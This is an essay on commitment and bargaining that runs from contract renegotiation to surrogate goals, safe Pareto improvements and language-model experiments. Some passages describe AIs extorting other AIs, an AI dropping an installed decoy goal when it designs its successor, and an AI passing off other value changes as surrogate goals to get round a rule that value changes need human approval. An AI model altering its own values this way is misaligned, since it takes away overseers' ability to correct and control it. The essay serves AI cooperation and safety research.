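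The contract can still deter entry if the firm or the workers have private information. Such information usually makes contracts worse for the people who sign them, but here it benefits them at the competitor's expense. Suppose that cutting output would save the firm either 10 or 4, with equal probability, and only the firm knows which. The workers make one final offer to waive the severance pay for a price. If they ask for 4, the firm always accepts. If they ask for 10, it accepts half the time, so they get 5 on average. They therefore ask for 10, and if the saving is only 4, the firm refuses and keeps output high. This invented example illustrates Dewatripont's finding that output can stay high after entry even when this hurts both parties.

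Outsiders also have to worry that the parties to a public contract will change it in private. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, modelled two delegates with private information who compete on behalf of two principals. They found that a public contract can influence the other side even if the parties can secretly renegotiate it. Whether it does depends on how one delegate's action changes the other's incentive to act in the same way, and on how the opponent's action directly affects each principal.

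In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) asked whether a contract can work as a commitment when outsiders never see it. It cannot if everyone knows that the principal and delegate have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract would solve the usual problems between them. But these conditions typically fail, and Katz showed that terms meant only to motivate a delegate or protect it from risk can then also commit the delegate.

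In the running example, a delegate might receive a tenth of any gain and bear none of the losses, perhaps because it couldn't afford them. If the counterpart shares, the delegate earns 0.2 by demanding everything and 0.1 by sharing. If the counterpart demands everything, the delegate earns nothing either way. So it will demand everything, and a counterpart that knows such pay is normal can predict this without reading the contract.

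### What the third party can't see

Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, explain why a contract loses its value as a commitment when it can be renegotiated without friction. To prevent a situation, the contract has to make somebody act against their original interests if that situation arises. But once it arises, the parties can always gain by changing the contract. Gerratana and Koçkesen then look for cases where commitment survives because one party to the contract can't see what the opponent did.

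One of their examples is an ultimatum game. A proposer makes either a low offer, worth 1 to the responder, or a generous one, worth 3. Without a contract, the responder would accept the low offer because rejecting it brings nothing, so the proposer makes the low offer.

Now suppose the responder signs a contract with a third party who requires an expected fee of 1. The responder pays 1 if it accepts an offer and nothing if it rejects. It now gets nothing whether it accepts or rejects a low offer, so it is willing to reject. A generous offer is still worth 2 after the fee. A proposer who expects the responder to reject a low offer makes the generous one, and the responder ends up with 2 instead of 1.

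If a low offer arrives anyway, the responder would like to renegotiate. It could accept the offer and pay a reduced fee of 0.5, leaving the responder and the third party each 0.5 better off than if the responder rejected the offer. But the third party sees only whether the responder accepts, not what the proposer offered. It may suspect that the offer was generous and that the responder just wants to avoid half the fee. If it refuses the reduced fee for this reason, the responder's threat to reject low offers remains credible. If the third party could see the offer, it would agree to the reduced fee, and the proposer could safely make the low offer.

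The third party's ignorance doesn't help in the other example, a version of the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. The second player would like to commit to one action whatever the first player does. Since that action would always be the same, the third party expects the same fee in every case. It will therefore accept any new contract that guarantees it slightly more, without needing to know what has happened, so the second player can always buy its way out of the commitment.

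This is a problem for a delegate that is supposed to demand everything in the running example. Suppose the delegate sees what the counterpart has done before it acts, while the other party to its contract sees only the delegate's own action. A contract that makes the delegate demand everything from everyone then has the weakness just described, because if the counterpart has already demanded everything, the parties to the contract can save 3 by agreeing that the delegate will yield.

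A contract of this kind can't create a conditional refuser either. To make the delegate resist a full demand, it would have to pay at least 3 more for demanding everything than for sharing. But the delegate would then also demand everything from counterparts that share, since it would collect both the bonus and the whole prize. The ultimatum game is easier because the delegate gives up less by rejecting a low offer than by rejecting a generous one. In the running example, demanding everything is worse for the delegate when its counterpart also demands everything, which is when the delegate is supposed to resist.

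Hidden contracts don't guarantee commitment, even where it is possible. In the ultimatum game, the low offer is also an equilibrium if the proposer can't see the contract. *Commitment without reputation* (Gerratana and Kockesen, 2015) found that visible contracts give the second mover the best result that any suitable renegotiation-proof strategy can achieve, while hidden ones allow a range of results.

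A contract can still bind the parties if something stops them from recognising or sharing the gains from a new deal. Private information, hidden moves, or the lack of any way for one party to compensate the other can do this. Dewatripont and Maskin also consider a lender that wants to discourage bad projects by threatening not to refinance them. Once it has made the initial loan, refinancing is worthwhile, so the threat isn't credible if it has more money to lend. The threat is more credible if the lender has no spare funds.

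The parties could also promise to pay an outsider a large sum if they ever renegotiate. But they can bribe the outsider to release them from the promise, the same flaw Schelling saw in the house buyer's bet. Dewatripont and Maskin conclude that a reputation for being incorruptible could be valuable, and that a market might develop for third parties who have one.

### Commitments that nobody wants to reopen

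A contract changes what people earn from an action but not what they want, so they readily renegotiate when they would have to carry out a threat to fight. An agent that has rewritten its own values doesn't need a partner's consent to keep its commitment and may no longer want to escape it. This is probably the best argument for bargaining with fixed values, because it holds even if others can inspect how the agent makes decisions.

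However, agents that can rewrite their values alone might also agree to rewrite them together. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares AIs with companies, which can cooperate by trading or merging. Trading requires bargaining and enforcing contracts, and the parties miss some deals because they have different information. Merging avoids some of these problems, but for companies it makes it harder to ensure that employees serve the owners. Dai thought merging might suit AIs much better, since two of them could create a third to act for both. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* predicts that AIs will coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can, for example by combining their utility functions.

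Whether two stubborn agents would agree to this depends on their values when they meet. In the table, fighting is worth −3 to every agent, and winning the whole prize is worth 2.

| Agent's values | Worth of yielding | Worth of equal sharing | If two such agents are about to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about its payoff | 0 | 1 | Both would rather share |
| Hates yielding | −4 | 1 | Both would rather share |
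| Hates yielding and sharing | −4 | −4 | Both would rather fight than share |

An agent that hates yielding demands everything whatever its counterpart does, so it takes the whole prize from one that yields. But two such agents are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by demanding everything, yet both prefer sharing to a fight. Both would welcome an enforceable agreement to share, or a joint change of values with the same effect. If they meet repeatedly, they can sustain sharing without changing their values, by making a cheater do penance. Cheating gains an agent 1 and a round of penance loses it 5, so penance works for any discount factor δ of at least 0.2.

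An agent that also hates sharing is harder to deal with, like the agents that would take no less than $80 out of $100, but it might still toss a coin for the whole prize if something could force the loser to yield. The toss is worth −1 on average, which is better than the −3 from fighting. Both agents would prefer to fight only if yielding were worth less than −8 to each of them. Values therefore have to be very extreme to rule out every joint offer, and two agents with such values will always fight each other.

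When two agents jointly rewrite their values, each has to be sure that the other has really changed, since one that softens its values while the other only pretends to will end up yielding. Building a shared successor and handing over resources at the same time would reduce this risk. A large neural network may also have no explicit utility function to combine with another's, although two such networks could still try to build a successor that serves both.

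The agents also have to agree on how much weight the new values give each side, so they are bargaining again. A stubborn agent that is about to fight another stubborn agent has reason to compromise. But one facing an agent that yields expects to get 2, and would get only 1 from a compromise that weighted both sides equally. Rewriting values together can therefore keep stubborn agents from fighting each other, but it doesn't take away what they win from agents that yield.

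## Surrogate goals: moving a threat to a harmless target

The target of a threat can set up a surrogate goal alone, whereas two agents can rewrite their values together only if both agree. The target gives its delegate an extra goal to protect as firmly as it protects the target's real interests. The target doesn't care about this extra goal, so it loses nothing if a negotiation fails and the threatener carries out a threat against that goal.

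Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The name comes from Baumann's 2017 blog post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can demand money by threatening to kill her. Alice therefore makes herself care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead, and Alice is as likely to pay as before. If she refuses and Bob carries out this threat, he makes the sphere and Alice stays alive.

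People can't easily make themselves care about platinum spheres, so Baumann expects surrogate goals to suit AI systems better. Other AIs could try to extort an AI that controls a lot of money and has learned what people value, and their most effective threat might be to kill people.

### Burning 100 instead of doing 1,000 of damage

Suppose somebody demands 300 from a business and threatens to run negative advertisements if it refuses. The advertisements would cost the threatener 100 and the business 1,000. The business's delegate gives in 60% of the time, and the threatener always carries out the threat when the delegate refuses. With a surrogate goal, the delegate treats a threat to burn 100 in banknotes exactly as it would the threat of advertisements.

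| | Business loses | Threatener gains |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate pays | 300 | 300 |
| Delegate refuses, advertisements run | 1,000 | −100 |
| Delegate refuses, threatener burns 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Average with the ordinary threat | 580 | 140 |
| Average with the surrogate threat | 180 | 140 |

The business saves 400 on average because it avoids a 40% chance of losing 1,000. The threatener's income doesn't change, so it has no reason to resist the arrangement. Nobody has to work out a fair payment, either.

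But the business still pays 180 on average, and Baumann says that surrogate goals don't stop extortion or keep malicious agents from getting rich from it. A policy of always refusing can do better, since it deters sensible threateners that know about it. This policy costs the business 1,000 whenever somebody goes ahead with a threat anyway, so it is cheaper than the surrogate goal if fewer than 18% of potential threateners go ahead.

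A surrogate goal can also make refusal less dangerous. In the contest over the prize, suppose a conditional refuser treats a counterpart who destroys 3 units of the counterpart's own wealth as seriously as it would treat a fight. A stubborn agent that meets resistance can then destroy 3 units of its wealth instead of attacking. It still ends up at −3, but the refuser gets 0. Yielders also get 0 against stubborn agents, so they no longer do better than refusers when stubborn agents keep appearing. The stubborn agent still gets 2 from anyone who yields.

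This works only if the stubborn agent is flexible about how it enforces its demand. An agent that enjoys hurting its opponents won't accept a bonfire as a substitute. A surrogate goal also can't redirect harm that the other side profits from directly. Thieves take goods because they want them, so no change in the owner's preferences will make them take something worthless instead.

### What a good surrogate needs

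The surrogate goal shouldn't interfere with anything else the agent does. Baumann gives the sphere an odd size so that such spheres hardly ever occur and Alice won't spend her time preventing them. A neater solution is a dormant goal, which takes effect only when somebody makes a threat. The agent then has to distinguish threats from offers of trade, which Baumann thinks is quite difficult.

Threats also have to move to the surrogate goal, which doesn't happen automatically. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a threat to kill her would target both goals. Even if the goals were unrelated, Bob might threaten both to put more pressure on her. Baumann suggests making the surrogate open-ended, so that Alice dislikes bigger spheres more. A threatener who wants more pressure can then threaten to make a larger sphere instead of also threatening her life.

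In the example with the business, the threatener earns 140 from either threat, so it has no reason to prefer the surrogate threat to the advertisements. There are two ways to give it one. The first is to make the surrogate threat slightly cheaper. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes this with a ratio α, where the target is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible real threat that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. If α is 1.25, the delegate treats burning 80 like running advertisements that cost 100, and the threatener earns 148 instead of 140. If everyone believes the delegate, α needs to be only slightly above 1.

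The other way is to resist real threats more often. If the delegate gave in to threats of advertisements only 55% of the time, the threatener would earn 120 from such threats and would prefer to threaten a burning. But some threateners may not know about or understand the surrogate goal. Against those threateners, the business would lose 615 on average, compared with 580 if it had changed nothing.

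Baumann's most distinctive condition is *threatener-neutrality*, which requires the surrogate to leave threats about as attractive as before. If it makes them more attractive, the agent will face more extortion. Threateners may also punish the agent for adopting a surrogate that makes threats less attractive, and they would target its real goals, because it has no others when it makes the decision. Baumann doesn't consider this a decisive argument against tougher measures, but he suggests adopting a surrogate goal before trying any of them, so that retaliation falls on the surrogate.

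Neutrality is hard to maintain because circumstances change. Better mining could make platinum spheres cheap, or other industries could use up the platinum. Neutrality is easier to maintain with a surrogate that resembles the real goal. An agent could also use a rule that picks a different surrogate for each situation.

With many agents, the surrogate goals also have to match the original goals in who cares about them. Suppose Alice's relatives also want her to live, and each of them adopts a different surrogate goal. A threat to kill Alice pressures the whole family, but a threat to make her sphere pressures only her, so Bob may prefer the death threat. If they all adopt the same surrogate, a threat meant for one of them also hurts the others. Baumann proposes a shared system that assigns similar surrogates to similar goals, but it is unclear how the agents would agree on one, and some might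 gain by choosing a surrogate other than their assigned one.

### If the threatener has doubts

If Bob thinks Alice is lying about the sphere, he will threaten her life. She has then wasted her effort, but she is otherwise no worse off than if she had never adopted the goal, since she still cares about survival and responds as she always did.

A little doubt is enough to cause this. Suppose the threatener thinks the delegate has probably adopted the surrogate goal, but that a delegate without that goal would never pay to prevent a burning. The ordinary threat still earns 140.

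| Threatener's confidence in the surrogate | Earnings from threatening to burn 100 | Burning must cost less than |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 140 | 100 |
| 90% | 116 | 48 |
| 80% | 92 | 8 |
| 75% | 80 | No cost is low enough |

The last column gives the cost at which the two threats would be equally profitable. At 90% confidence, the delegate must treat burning less than 48 as seriously as advertisements that cost 100, so α must be above 2. DiGiovanni notes that a higher α can compensate threateners for the risk that the surrogate is a fake, but on these figures the required α rises quickly as confidence falls. Below about 78%, no α is high enough, because the threatener would prefer the advertisements even if the surrogate threat cost nothing to carry out.

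Once Alice really hates platinum spheres, she also has an incentive to hide it, because people who know could threaten her with something she cares about. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. AI systems might have less trouble, since a threatener may be able to simulate its target accurately, and developers could build in a surrogate goal from the start.

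Without such transparency, observers mostly learn what an agent values from what it does. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) points out that this makes two of the conditions conflict. Alice takes precautions against death every day, so Bob can easily believe that she wants to live. But if the surrogate goal never interferes with her life, she does nothing about spheres, and Bob has no evidence that she cares about them. She could spend money on preventing spheres to convince him, but she chose such an unusual object to avoid that sort of waste.

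### Neutral surrogates deflect only some threats

Even a fully credible surrogate goal can fail because the threatener knows things that the target doesn't. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) analyzes this problem in a small model.

1. The threatener demands an amount *R*. If the target pays, the game ends.
2. If the target refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out a threat that does harm *T*. Its payoff from doing so is θ, which only the threatener knows.
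3. If θ were always negative, the threatener would never go through with it, and the target could safely refuse. The threat works because θ might be positive, for example if a reputation for carrying out threats is valuable. The target pays if *R* is less than *T* times the probability that θ is at least 0. With a demand of 300 and a harm of 1,000, it pays if this probability is above 30%.
4. Adding a surrogate goal gives the threatener two such payoffs, θ<sub>O</sub> for attacking the original goal and θ<sub>S</sub> for attacking the surrogate. It threatens the surrogate only if θ<sub>S</sub> is higher.

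If the threatener would carry out its threat with probability *p*, the surrogate saves the target *p* × *T* × P(θ<sub>S</sub> > θ<sub>O</sub>) on average. But a threat that costs less to carry out also strengthens the threatener's bargaining position. Baumann estimates this effect with the Nash bargaining solution. If a threat costs *C* to carry out and has credibility α (a number from 0 to 1, unrelated to DiGiovanni's ratio), the target pays α(*T* − *C*)/2. For a fully credible threat that does 1,000 of harm and costs 100, the payment is 450. If the cost falls to 80, the payment rises to 460, an increase equal to half of the threatener's saving.

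The target wants attacking the surrogate to cost the threatener only slightly less than attacking the real goal, but it can't observe those costs. The table below applies Baumann's formulas to invented figures: the two costs vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 20, the harm is 1,000, the threatener carries out 40% of its threats, and the threats are fully credible.

| Average discount on the surrogate threat | Chance that the threat moves | Average harm avoided | Average bargaining loss | Net gain |
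|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 200 | 6 | 194 |
| 20 | 76% | 304 | 12 | 292 |
| 40 | 92% | 369 | 21 | 348 |
| 60 | 98% | 393 | 30 | 363 |
| 80 | 99.8% | 399 | 40 | 359 |

A surrogate that costs the same on average to threaten as the real target deflects only half of the threats. To deflect nearly all of them, the target has to make itself noticeably easier to threaten. Baumann concludes that a target can't have both a high chance of deflection and a tiny bargaining loss when threateners have private information. In this example, accepting a bargaining loss to deflect more threats is well worth it because 1,000 is a large harm. It would be less worthwhile if the harm were smaller or the costs harder to guess. If the standard deviation were 40, deflecting the same share of threats would require doubling every discount in the table, which would also double the bargaining losses.

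A companion model in Baumann's *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (2019) covers a threatener unsure how vulnerable the surrogate is. Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the threatener's attitude to risk. A threatener that benefits disproportionately from very vulnerable targets will threaten an uncertain surrogate rather than a well-understood real goal with the same average vulnerability. The opposite kind of threatener wants above all to avoid a target that turns out to be almost immune, and Baumann gives it the payoff 1 − 1/*x*, where *x* is the target's vulnerability.

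Suppose such a threatener knows exactly how vulnerable the real goal is, but its estimate for the surrogate could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.6 in either direction. Baumann's formula requires the surrogate to be about 28% more vulnerable on average than the real goal. If the factor is 2.7, the surrogate has to be 2.7 times as vulnerable on average. The target can probably influence the average more than the uncertainty, so it may have to accept a large loss of bargaining power. It could reduce the uncertainty by visibly protecting the surrogate in everyday life, but that again wastes resources.

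### The temptation to resist a toy gun

After adopting a surrogate goal, the target no longer suffers when a negotiation fails, so it has an incentive to start refusing demands. Critics consider this incentive the main weakness of the approach.

One illustration is a caravan carrying goods worth 10 past a gang of bandits. Each side spends 1 on food, unless the bandits leave the caravan alone and forage. If the caravan gives in to armed bandits, goods worth 2 are ruined and the two sides split the rest. If it resists them, the goods are lost and both sides get hurt. With toy guns, nothing gets ruined. Payoffs are listed with the caravan's first.

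| | Real guns | Toy guns | Bandits stay away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caravan gives in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 9, 0 |
| Caravan resists | −2, −2 | 9, −1 | 9, 0 |

If the caravan promises to treat toy guns like real ones, each side can get 4 instead of 3. But when the bandits arrive with toy guns, the caravan gets 9 by driving on. Bandits who expect this will bring real guns, and each side gets 3 again.

The owner needn't plan to cheat. Owners who know that the bandits carry toys may gradually come to prefer bolder drivers, or the bolder drivers may bring in more profit and get more work. If bandits can't tell which drivers have become bolder, an owner does better with drivers who always resist once more than half of the bandits have switched to toys. (With a one-sided surrogate goal, the threatener's own cost of conflict stays the same, so the temptation to bargain harder falls mainly on the target.)

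Defenders answer that adopting a surrogate goal means committing not to take a tougher stance afterwards. They see the objection as similar to the argument for taking both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem, because an agent that would always seize the last advantage never gets the offer.

The exact wording of the commitment matters. A caravan could promise to respond to toy guns as it does to real ones, and then decide to resist both. To rule this out, it has to promise to respond to toy guns as it would respond to real ones if only real guns existed. Bandits should insist on this second promise. The critics accept that it would solve the problem, but they doubt that anyone can verify it, because nobody can observe how a caravan would behave in a world without toy guns.

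One practical suggestion is to hire a lawyer and pay according to the result, counting a surrogate loss as if it were real. The lawyer then has good reason to bargain as though toy guns were dangerous, even knowing that the client doesn't mind them. But a client with nothing to fear from toy guns might deliberately choose an aggressive lawyer. This is harder to do if the client always uses the same lawyer, or if an AI with the surrogate goal makes all the decisions that could affect the negotiation.

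Reputation could help too. If bandits know that one company's caravans honour toy guns, they can use toys against that company and real guns against the rest. The company then does better than its competitors, as long as threatening it hasn't become much more attractive. But a single driver who breaks the rule could persuade the bandits to bring real guns again.

The agent might also spend its resources defending the surrogate. For example, an agent that fears toy guns as much as real ones might campaign to ban toy guns. Dormant goals are meant to prevent this, and so is limiting the fear to threats from counterparts who know about the arrangement.

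Sceptics also wonder why people don't already do this if it works. Perhaps people can't make the necessary commitments because they are too hard to read and can change their minds too easily. Or they may already do it without noticing, for example when they shout at each other instead of fighting, though the real reason for that may be fear of the police. Baumann suggests that strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books might work as surrogate goals for a country or a religion, but he considers this debatable and doubts that anybody planned it.

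### Whose values change, and for how long

Alice changes her own values when she learns to hate platinum spheres. In the version with a delegate, only the delegate's values change, so the business keeps its original goals and can still reconsider them. A surrogate goal of this kind therefore differs from the fixed values of a stubborn agent, which determine what the agent itself will pursue from then on.

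The delegate might not need new values either. DiGiovanni points out that it can adopt a policy of giving in to surrogate threats as often as to comparable real ones, without disliking the surrogate outcome in general. Similarly, Baumann notes that if the best policy is to take threats about spheres seriously, an updateless agent will follow it without changing its goals.

Agents that do change their goals have difficulty making the change last. Yudkowsky independently arrived at a similar idea in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017). He was concerned that an AI with an exact description of human values would also have an exact description of the worst possible outcome. A single flipped bit could make the AI pursue that outcome, and an extortionist could threaten to bring it about. He considered adding a decoy to the AI's goals, so that the outcome it ranked worst would be someone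 writing a particular string of characters on a piece of paper.

Yudkowsky concluded that this wouldn't work without changes. The AI would notice that the paper is likely to appear only because the AI is known to fear it, so it would remove the fear when designing its successor. He then suggested using an event that would happen at least once anyway, and giving it so little weight that the AI would make only a small effort to prevent it. The AI would then have less reason to think its own fear had caused the event.

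Baumann adds that an agent that cares about spheres might protect them with a second surrogate goal, for the same reason it adopted the first. He thinks an agent can prevent both problems by committing not to change its goals again, perhaps by caring about this for its own sake. But he notes, crediting Johannes Treutlein, that the agent may later discover good reasons to change its goals that have nothing to do with threats. Such a commitment would bring back the fixed values that the surrogate goal was supposed to make unnecessary.

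A narrower commitment would probably be enough. The agent has to keep the surrogate goal and its weight relative to the real goals, at least while it is bargaining, but can otherwise remain open to change. If it comes to care twice as much about a real goal, the surrogate's weight has to rise to match, or threateners will target the real goal again.

A surrogate goal also fails to deflect threats if the business can drop it after a threat is made. Suppose somebody has threatened to burn 100 unless the business pays 300. The business could save 300 by telling its delegate to stop caring about burnt money. If it can do this, the threatener will expect it to and will choose the advertisements instead. A delegate that is only under contract to treat burnt money as a loss has the same weakness as the contracts discussed earlier, because it and the business can agree to cancel the contract once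 a threat is made. A delegate with a real aversion to burning money has less reason to agree to stop treating it as a loss.

Before anyone has made a threat, however, the business could openly drop the surrogate goal. Threateners would have little reason to object, since they would go back to threatening advertisements and earn the same as before. A surrogate goal could therefore come with a notice period longer than any single negotiation. The business would lose its protection when the period ended, but it would never have to bind itself permanently.

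DiGiovanni also sees a risk in acting too late. Surrogate goals arguably work only if the agent adopts them before any other bargaining commitments. An agent that settles its demands first and adds the surrogate goal afterwards may demand too much, whereas one that already has the goal will have something to lose when it chooses its demands. This favors giving AI systems surrogate goals early, even though people will know less then about how to design them.

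Rules that keep an AI's values fixed could prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, in case its goals go wrong. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any humans. The exception would need careful drafting, since an AI could try to pass off other changes to its values as surrogate goals.

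### Tests on language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can treat a harmless threat like a harmful one. They knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals. Each of their 101 scenarios contains an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. In one scenario, a fraudulent company pressures a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory by threatening to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant or, in the surrogate version, to burn its own money.

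The researchers first measured how often each model gave in to the ordinary threat, using 20 answers per scenario. They then tried to make it give in to the surrogate threat equally often, in four ways:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples, taught the model to answer surrogate threats in the way it had answered ordinary ones.
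- A three-step procedure asked the model to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat and respond to the translation, each in a separate conversation.
- A variant of this procedure used a model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the translation step.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, followed closely by the three-step procedure, and the plain prompt did much worse. This ranking held across the models, but the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. They used 69 of the scenarios for training and kept 32 for testing. Training the model on its own earlier answers worked better than using answers from the stronger GPT-4.

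The three-step procedure keeps the model from facing the caravan's temptation. A model told that a threat is harmless might be less inclined to pay, which would defeat the purpose. Here, the conversation that produces the decision contains only the translated threat, so the model doesn't learn that nothing is at stake. If the first two steps are accurate, its response has to match its ordinary behaviour. The owner still faces the temptation, because they could replace the model with a tougher one.

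It also had the smallest side effects. The researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat, such as a bush fire approaching a house with cash inside. Ideally, the surrogate goal would not change the model's behaviour in these scenarios.

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step procedure | 1–5%, depending on the model |
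| Prompt, with written reasoning | A bit over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | 9% |
| Prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10% |

The models also faced pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The three-step procedure and fine-tuning generally didn't make them more likely to give in to these threats, but the effect of the plain prompt varied by model. The plain prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on some general tests, mostly because the model refused more questions. GPT-4's scores didn't drop in the same way.

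GPT-3.5 refused to translate many of the threats, so its results for the three-step procedure cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The missing scenarios may well differ from the rest. All three models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

The researchers partly created the models' original behaviour. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats, which would have made a surrogate goal trivial to implement. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to serious ones. The researchers therefore wrote detailed instructions telling the models to yield to effective threats and ignore silly ones. The experiment shows that a model can apply a given pattern of responses to a new kind of threat, whether or not the pattern is sensible.

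The experiment also tested only the target's behaviour. No model played a threatener that could choose between spreading rumours and burning money, so the experiment doesn't show whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal or switch to threatening to burn money. The target could only give in or refuse. A real restaurant owner might respond to rumours with a publicity campaign, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be. For such cases, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

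Later work has mostly gone in other directions. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses randomly generated games to test the more general theory that includes surrogate goals as a special case. DiGiovanni plans to test whether current language models make commitments that would prevent them from using such methods later. He reports that the models he has tried are mostly poor at reasoning about the theory, even when given a lot of background material.

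## Safe Pareto improvements: the same bargaining with better outcomes

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which change the game that delegates play so that everyone ends up at least as well off as in the original game, whatever the delegates do.

### Two countries and a desert

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament appoints a commission to act for it because it trusts the commission's judgement more than its own. Each commission decides whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert.

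If both countries raise armies, the payoffs are those of the running example, and two demands lead to war. A country without an army gets −5 against a country that has one, so both commissions will raise armies. If neither country had an army, two demands would do no harm and each country would get 1.

The parliaments can use this by forbidding both commissions to raise an army and telling them to treat the outcome where both make unarmed demands as though each country had lost 3. They might enforce the second instruction by cutting the commissions' pay accordingly.

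| What the commissions do | Payoffs with armies | What the commissions now aim for | What the countries now get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both hold back | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that when both make demands, each side gets 1 instead of going to war. A stubborn commission that would have won the whole desert still wins it.

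The parliaments might not manage to agree on equal shares directly. If each expects its own commission to win the whole prize, worth 2, no division can give both what they expect. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add that players may claim to expect victory, whatever they believe, to get better terms. The new instructions avoid this dispute because they are an improvement whichever side is right.

Each parliament makes its instructions conditional on the other's. If Bobbesia doesn't give matching instructions, Aliceland's commission will arm and demand everything. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that neither side then gains by giving different instructions, provided that each would get at least as much by default as it could secure against an opponent trying to hurt it. In this example, each could secure 0 against such an opponent.

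### The definition

Let Γ be the original game and Γ′ the changed one. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome that the delegates would reach in Γ, and let *u*ᵢ be the value that principal *i* puts on an outcome. Γ′ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

*u*ᵢ(Π(Γ′)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(Γ)) for every principal *i*, with certainty.

The improvement is strict if at least one principal also has some chance of gaining. The principals don't need to assign probabilities to what the delegates will do in either game, but they do need a view on how play in one game relates to play in the other.

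The demand for certainty rules out some deals that would be better on average. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the winner gets 4 and the loser 0, and each side might win half the time, for an average of 2. Another outcome would give both sides 3, but no safe improvement can give them that average, because whoever would have won must still get at least 4. If the players can also pay each other, they can raise every payoff by 1, so that the winner gets 5, the loser gets 1 and both average 3.

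Sometimes one principal can make the change alone. Suppose two robots must each choose between two projects, and both do better if they work on the same one. Robot 1 also has an incentive to steal a shared resource, so Robot 2 guards it, which slows both of them down. Robot 1's owner can forbid theft and give Robot 1 payoffs that keep its choice of project as difficult as before. Robot 2 then stops guarding the resource. If both would have chosen the first project, their owners get 3 and 5 instead of 2 and 4.

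Robot 1's owner could instead order it to work on the owner's preferred project, leaving Robot 2 to follow. But Robot 2's owner may be committed to resisting such tricks, though they have no reason to resist a change that leaves both owners better off.

### Do delegates drop dominated actions?

One of the two assumptions the argument needs concerns *strictly dominated* actions, which give an agent less than some other action would, whatever the other side does. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates never choose such actions, and that removing them from the game doesn't affect what the delegates choose. The parliaments can therefore ignore the possibility that a commission would stay unarmed by default.

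Game theorists rarely dispute this assumption for a single game between players who can't bind themselves, but it is less plausible in other settings. Cooperation is dominated in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but players who meet repeatedly can sustain it through penance, and programs that read each other's code can do so in a single round. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume that the delegates can't make further commitments or appoint delegates of their own. This may be hard to guarantee for AI delegates, since an AI that others can trust to follow unusual instructions may also be able to make credible commitments.

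Language models sometimes choose dominated actions for no strategic reason. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), four models played the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. The larger ones cooperated nearly 100% of the time when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, whereas all four played a noisy mixture when the actions were called Circle and Square. Playing against a copy could be a good reason to cooperate, but that reason wouldn't depend on what the actions are called.

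### Do they play identical structures alike?

Oesterheld and Conitzer's other assumption is that, once the dominated actions are removed, delegates play *isomorphic* games the same way. Two games are isomorphic if you can turn one into the other by renaming its actions and, for each player, multiplying the payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant.

They show that the two assumptions are compatible by imagining a book with one page for every possible game structure. Delegates who remove the dominated actions from their game, find the matching page and follow its recommendation would satisfy both assumptions.

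Real players may respond to things that the payoffs leave out. Schelling observed that people often coordinate on whichever option stands out, and renaming the options can change which one stands out. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that such context should count as part of the game, so the principals would have to carry it over to the new version. They also mention that in the original story behind Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other, the winner is admired for taking a grave risk. The winner of a safer version might not be admired.

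Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested part of this assumption directly. Five commercial models, mostly small and cheap, played 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in which the researchers multiplied every penalty by a factor between 0.01 and 1,000. The scaling shouldn't matter to an agent that cares only about the penalties, but it changed cooperation substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. People also respond to the size of the stakes, though usually modestly.

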